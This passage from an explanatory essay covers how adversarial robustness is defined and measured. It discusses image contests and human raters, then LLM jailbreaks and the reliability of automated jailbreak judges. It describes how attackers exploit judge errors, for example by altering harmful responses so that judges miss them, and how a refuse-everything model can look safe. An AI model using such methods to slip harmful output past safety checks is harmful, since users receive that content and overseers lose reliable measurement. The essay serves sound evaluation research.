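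Even under the error-region definition, a low error rate doesn't guarantee robustness. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for any task on n uniformly random bits, and any classifier with a 1% error rate, about half of all inputs are within roughly 1.17√n bit flips of a mistake, or 117 flips when n is 10,000. Only a perfect classifier is exempt, because it has no error region. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't cover images, whose pixels are far from uniformly random.

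The error-region definition still has a budget, but the budget no longer has to be sound, because setting it too high can't turn a correct answer into an error. Researchers can therefore drop the budget altogether and require the classifier to be right on every input that an attacker could submit. The drawback is that this definition needs the oracle's label for every altered input, whereas the corrupted-instance definition needs labels only for the originals and prediction change needs none. As with Tramèr's lemma about aligned distances, a fast program that supplied all these labels would already solve the task, so they have to come from people or from a slow test.

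### Bird or bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have its code and parameters and could submit any image, whether or not they had started from an existing photograph. They would win if human judges unanimously called the image a bird and the classifier called it a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

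Because the contest didn't restrict images to a neighbourhood, it needed a task with a clear way to determine the correct label for any image. At least three people would judge each submission, and each had to be confident of their own answer and confident that no other judge would disagree. The object had to be complete and unobstructed and fill at least half the picture, and toys and paintings didn't count. An attacker gains nothing from a picture that divides the judges, so these rules remove the problem of images that fade from one class to another.

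The classifier may also abstain, so it doesn't have to put an exact boundary between birds and bicycles, as long as it never confuses a clear example of one with the other. To rule out a classifier that always abstains, Brown and colleagues required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. But a classifier could still win by abstaining on every attack, even though its robust accuracy, which requires the correct answer, would then be zero. Abstaining on every attack would be acceptable for a program that can pass doubtful pictures to a person, but less so for a car that has to decide at once whether to brake.

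The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed sets of L_infinity changes, L_2 changes, and rotations and shifts. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms gives the scores when each classifier abstains on 20% of the pictures. An ordinary network scored 100% on unaltered pictures and 1.6% on the L_infinity changes. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and on every set of changes. As of April 2020, the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the contest itself.

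The contest seems never to have opened. Good First Issue's directory entry *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to September 2020. The warm-up is a poor substitute because defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had published a defence a few lines long that stopped the L_infinity and L_2 attacks without solving the underlying problem. It is therefore still unknown whether any classifier could have survived 90 days of unrestricted attacks on even this simple task.

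### Asking people whether an image looks altered

Later researchers who dropped the L_p budget mostly continued to start from a real photograph, and many claimed that people wouldn't notice their changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a standard procedure for testing such claims. By their definition, an altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if

- people most often give it the same label as the original
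- the classifier gives it a different label
- people's average rating of how real such images look is close to their rating of unaltered images.

The last condition requires the altered image to look like an ordinary photograph rather than stay close to the original. An attacker can repaint a wall behind the main object a completely different colour, provided the new colour looks natural.

Participants in the study first had to pass a colour vision test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average rating of its images was demonstrably within 0.2 of the average for real ones. Failing to find a difference wasn't enough, since a small study can easily miss one.

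Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants; three attacks changed colours and three used image-generating models. None came close to passing. Even the least noticeable attack left a gap of 1.1 points between the average ratings of real images (0.59) and altered ones (−0.52), and the largest gap was 2.7. The target was a classifier adversarially trained against L_infinity changes of 4/255. The researchers suggest that fooling it may have required more obvious changes than fooling an ordinary network.

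These ratings test only the condition about appearance. Participants didn't say what object they saw, although one attack produced new images that only vaguely resembled the originals. The most noticeable attack fooled the classifier on 92% of images, and the least noticeable on 8%. If people would still name the same object in the recoloured pictures, the classifier's answers are errors by the error-region definition, however unnatural the pictures look. Appearance ratings can show whether an attack would arouse suspicion, but finding the classifier's errors requires asking people for labels.

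Testing one attack on 50 participants costs about £215, or roughly 4p per rating. That is affordable for an evaluation but not for adversarial training. If training used one altered version of each of 50,000 images in each of 100 rounds, collecting three human labels per altered image would cost about £645,000 at the same rate.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, at less than $5 per attack. It correctly classified 96% of the real images and between 89% and 95% of the altered images from four attacks. It correctly classified only 61% and 29% of the altered images from the other two attacks, which people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better. Even the best of fifteen standard formulas for comparing an image with its original rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

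### When the people are wrong

Even when researchers can ask people for the correct label, the answers may be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images designed to mislead many different networks also influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that people are also influenced by changes that an observer might dismiss as harmless image faults. The effect on people's choices can be much weaker than the effect on a network, which may switch confidently to a wrong label. Diochnos and colleagues consider Elsayed's images so confusing that many people might have answered "I do not know" if they could.

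People's answers also depend on the options they are given. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict which labels networks will give to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this result. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak, varied with the list of permitted answers, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for this and other details of the design. The definition of a human oracle therefore has to specify the question, the permitted answers and the viewing time, since changing any of these could change an image's "correct" label.

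Judges' mistakes matter more as classifiers improve. Suppose a task has two classes, a classifier is wrong on 1% of altered images, and a judge is independently wrong on 2%. The classifier and judge disagree on about 3% of the images, and the judge is wrong in two-thirds of those cases. If three independent judges have to agree, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest, all three are wrong on only eight images in a million, but they also miss about 6% of the classifier's real errors.

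This calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's results cast doubt on that, because a change that influences one viewer may influence others in the same direction. Attackers can also look for images that people tend to misjudge. The contest would have allowed each team ten submissions a day, or 900 in 90 days. If 30% of people would confidently mislabel each image, about 24 images would get three wrong votes. Such images are hard to find when the classes are birds and bicycles, but probably easier to find when they are two similar breeds of dog. Brown and colleagues provided for this by letting defenders appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or decide for itself.

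### Prompts with no original

A language model takes a prompt and produces free text instead of a label from a fixed list. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Researchers have no accepted distance between prompts, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why a distance would be less useful here than for images. Changing an image of a cat into one of a dog changes its correct label, so a test on images needs a rule that excludes such changes. But a language model should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt, so an attack doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt. Its success depends only on the response, much as in the error-region definition without a budget.

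Without a distance, researchers still have to decide which prompts should count. Rando and colleagues point out that if a model only repeats harmful text the user supplied, this reveals no meaningful new weakness. Attacks and defences are also harder to compare without a common limit. They think work on loosely defined problems is worthwhile if it demonstrates a real danger, but recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. They mention limiting how much text an attacker may add to a prompt as one possibility. That would bring back a budget and, as with L_p, make results easier to compare.

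They also respond to the view that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images robustly, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs while an image classifier has to give the right answer in every context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to say what "never" producing it would mean. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge whether a set of technical instructions would work.

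A model that refuses every request produces nothing harmful, so an evaluation also has to measure usefulness. The bird-or-bicycle contest could measure usefulness with one private set of photographs, but a general-purpose model has no single test set. The oracle is clearer for a system that acts on a user's behalf, because a test can check whether it sent an email it shouldn't have. Such a test is like running a suspicious file in a sandbox. Realistic test environments are expensive to build, however.

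### Grading the grader

Most jailbreak evaluations use a program to judge responses, either a classifier trained to recognise harmful responses or a general language model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested one trained classifier and three language models. The classifier had a precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged) of 0.974. The language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

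Differences this large can determine the result of an evaluation. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 responses are harmful, so the true attack success rate is 20%. The table gives the rate each judge would produce, assuming the language models have a precision of 0.9.

| Judge | Harmful responses found | Responses flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 195 | 233 | 23% |
| Language model, recall 0.65 | 130 | 144 | 14% |
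| Language model, recall 0.06 | 12 | 13 | 1% |

Gao recommends measuring precision and recall on a sample that people have labelled, and correcting the reported rate for precision. That correction isn't enough for a judge with low recall. If a judge with precision 0.9 and recall 0.06 flags 13 responses, multiplying by the precision gives about 12 correct flags. Dividing that by the recall gives about 200, the number of responses it should have flagged. Precision and recall can also change with the kind of response, so a sample from one attack may give the wrong correction for another.

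*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit of language-model judges on the kinds of responses that arise in adversarial evaluations. On average, the judges did no better than a coin flip. Gao's trained classifier did much better, so the result doesn't show that every automated judge is useless. The audit didn't examine the effects of particular defences, and some defences make models produce meaningless text that could be even harder to grade. As *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains, differences in how researchers run an evaluation can look like differences in how robust the systems are.

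Replacing the distance with a judge solves the problem of unsound neighbourhoods, but an automated judge is itself a classifier, and attackers can look for its mistakes. Gao altered harmful responses while leaving the harmful text intact. This reversed each language-model judge's verdict in at least 57% of cases. Testing a judge for these sensitivity errors requires deciding which changes leave a response harmful, which is the original problem applied to responses instead of images.

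The judge's job can still be easier than the classifier's. In the contest, judges only had to confirm that a submitted picture clearly showed a bicycle, and they could take far longer than a deployed classifier can. A sandbox used as a judge can also be slow. This advantage disappears if the judge has to be fast, cheap to run and correct about every response. A developer with such a judge could prevent jailbreaks by using it to block harmful responses.

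With an imperfect judge, the same arrangement can make a defence look much better than it is. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence with a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly, because the filter blocks the responses the judge would have flagged. Harmful responses that both miss still reach the user but don't lower the score. Finding them requires a judge that makes different mistakes, such as people reading a sample of the responses the filter let through.
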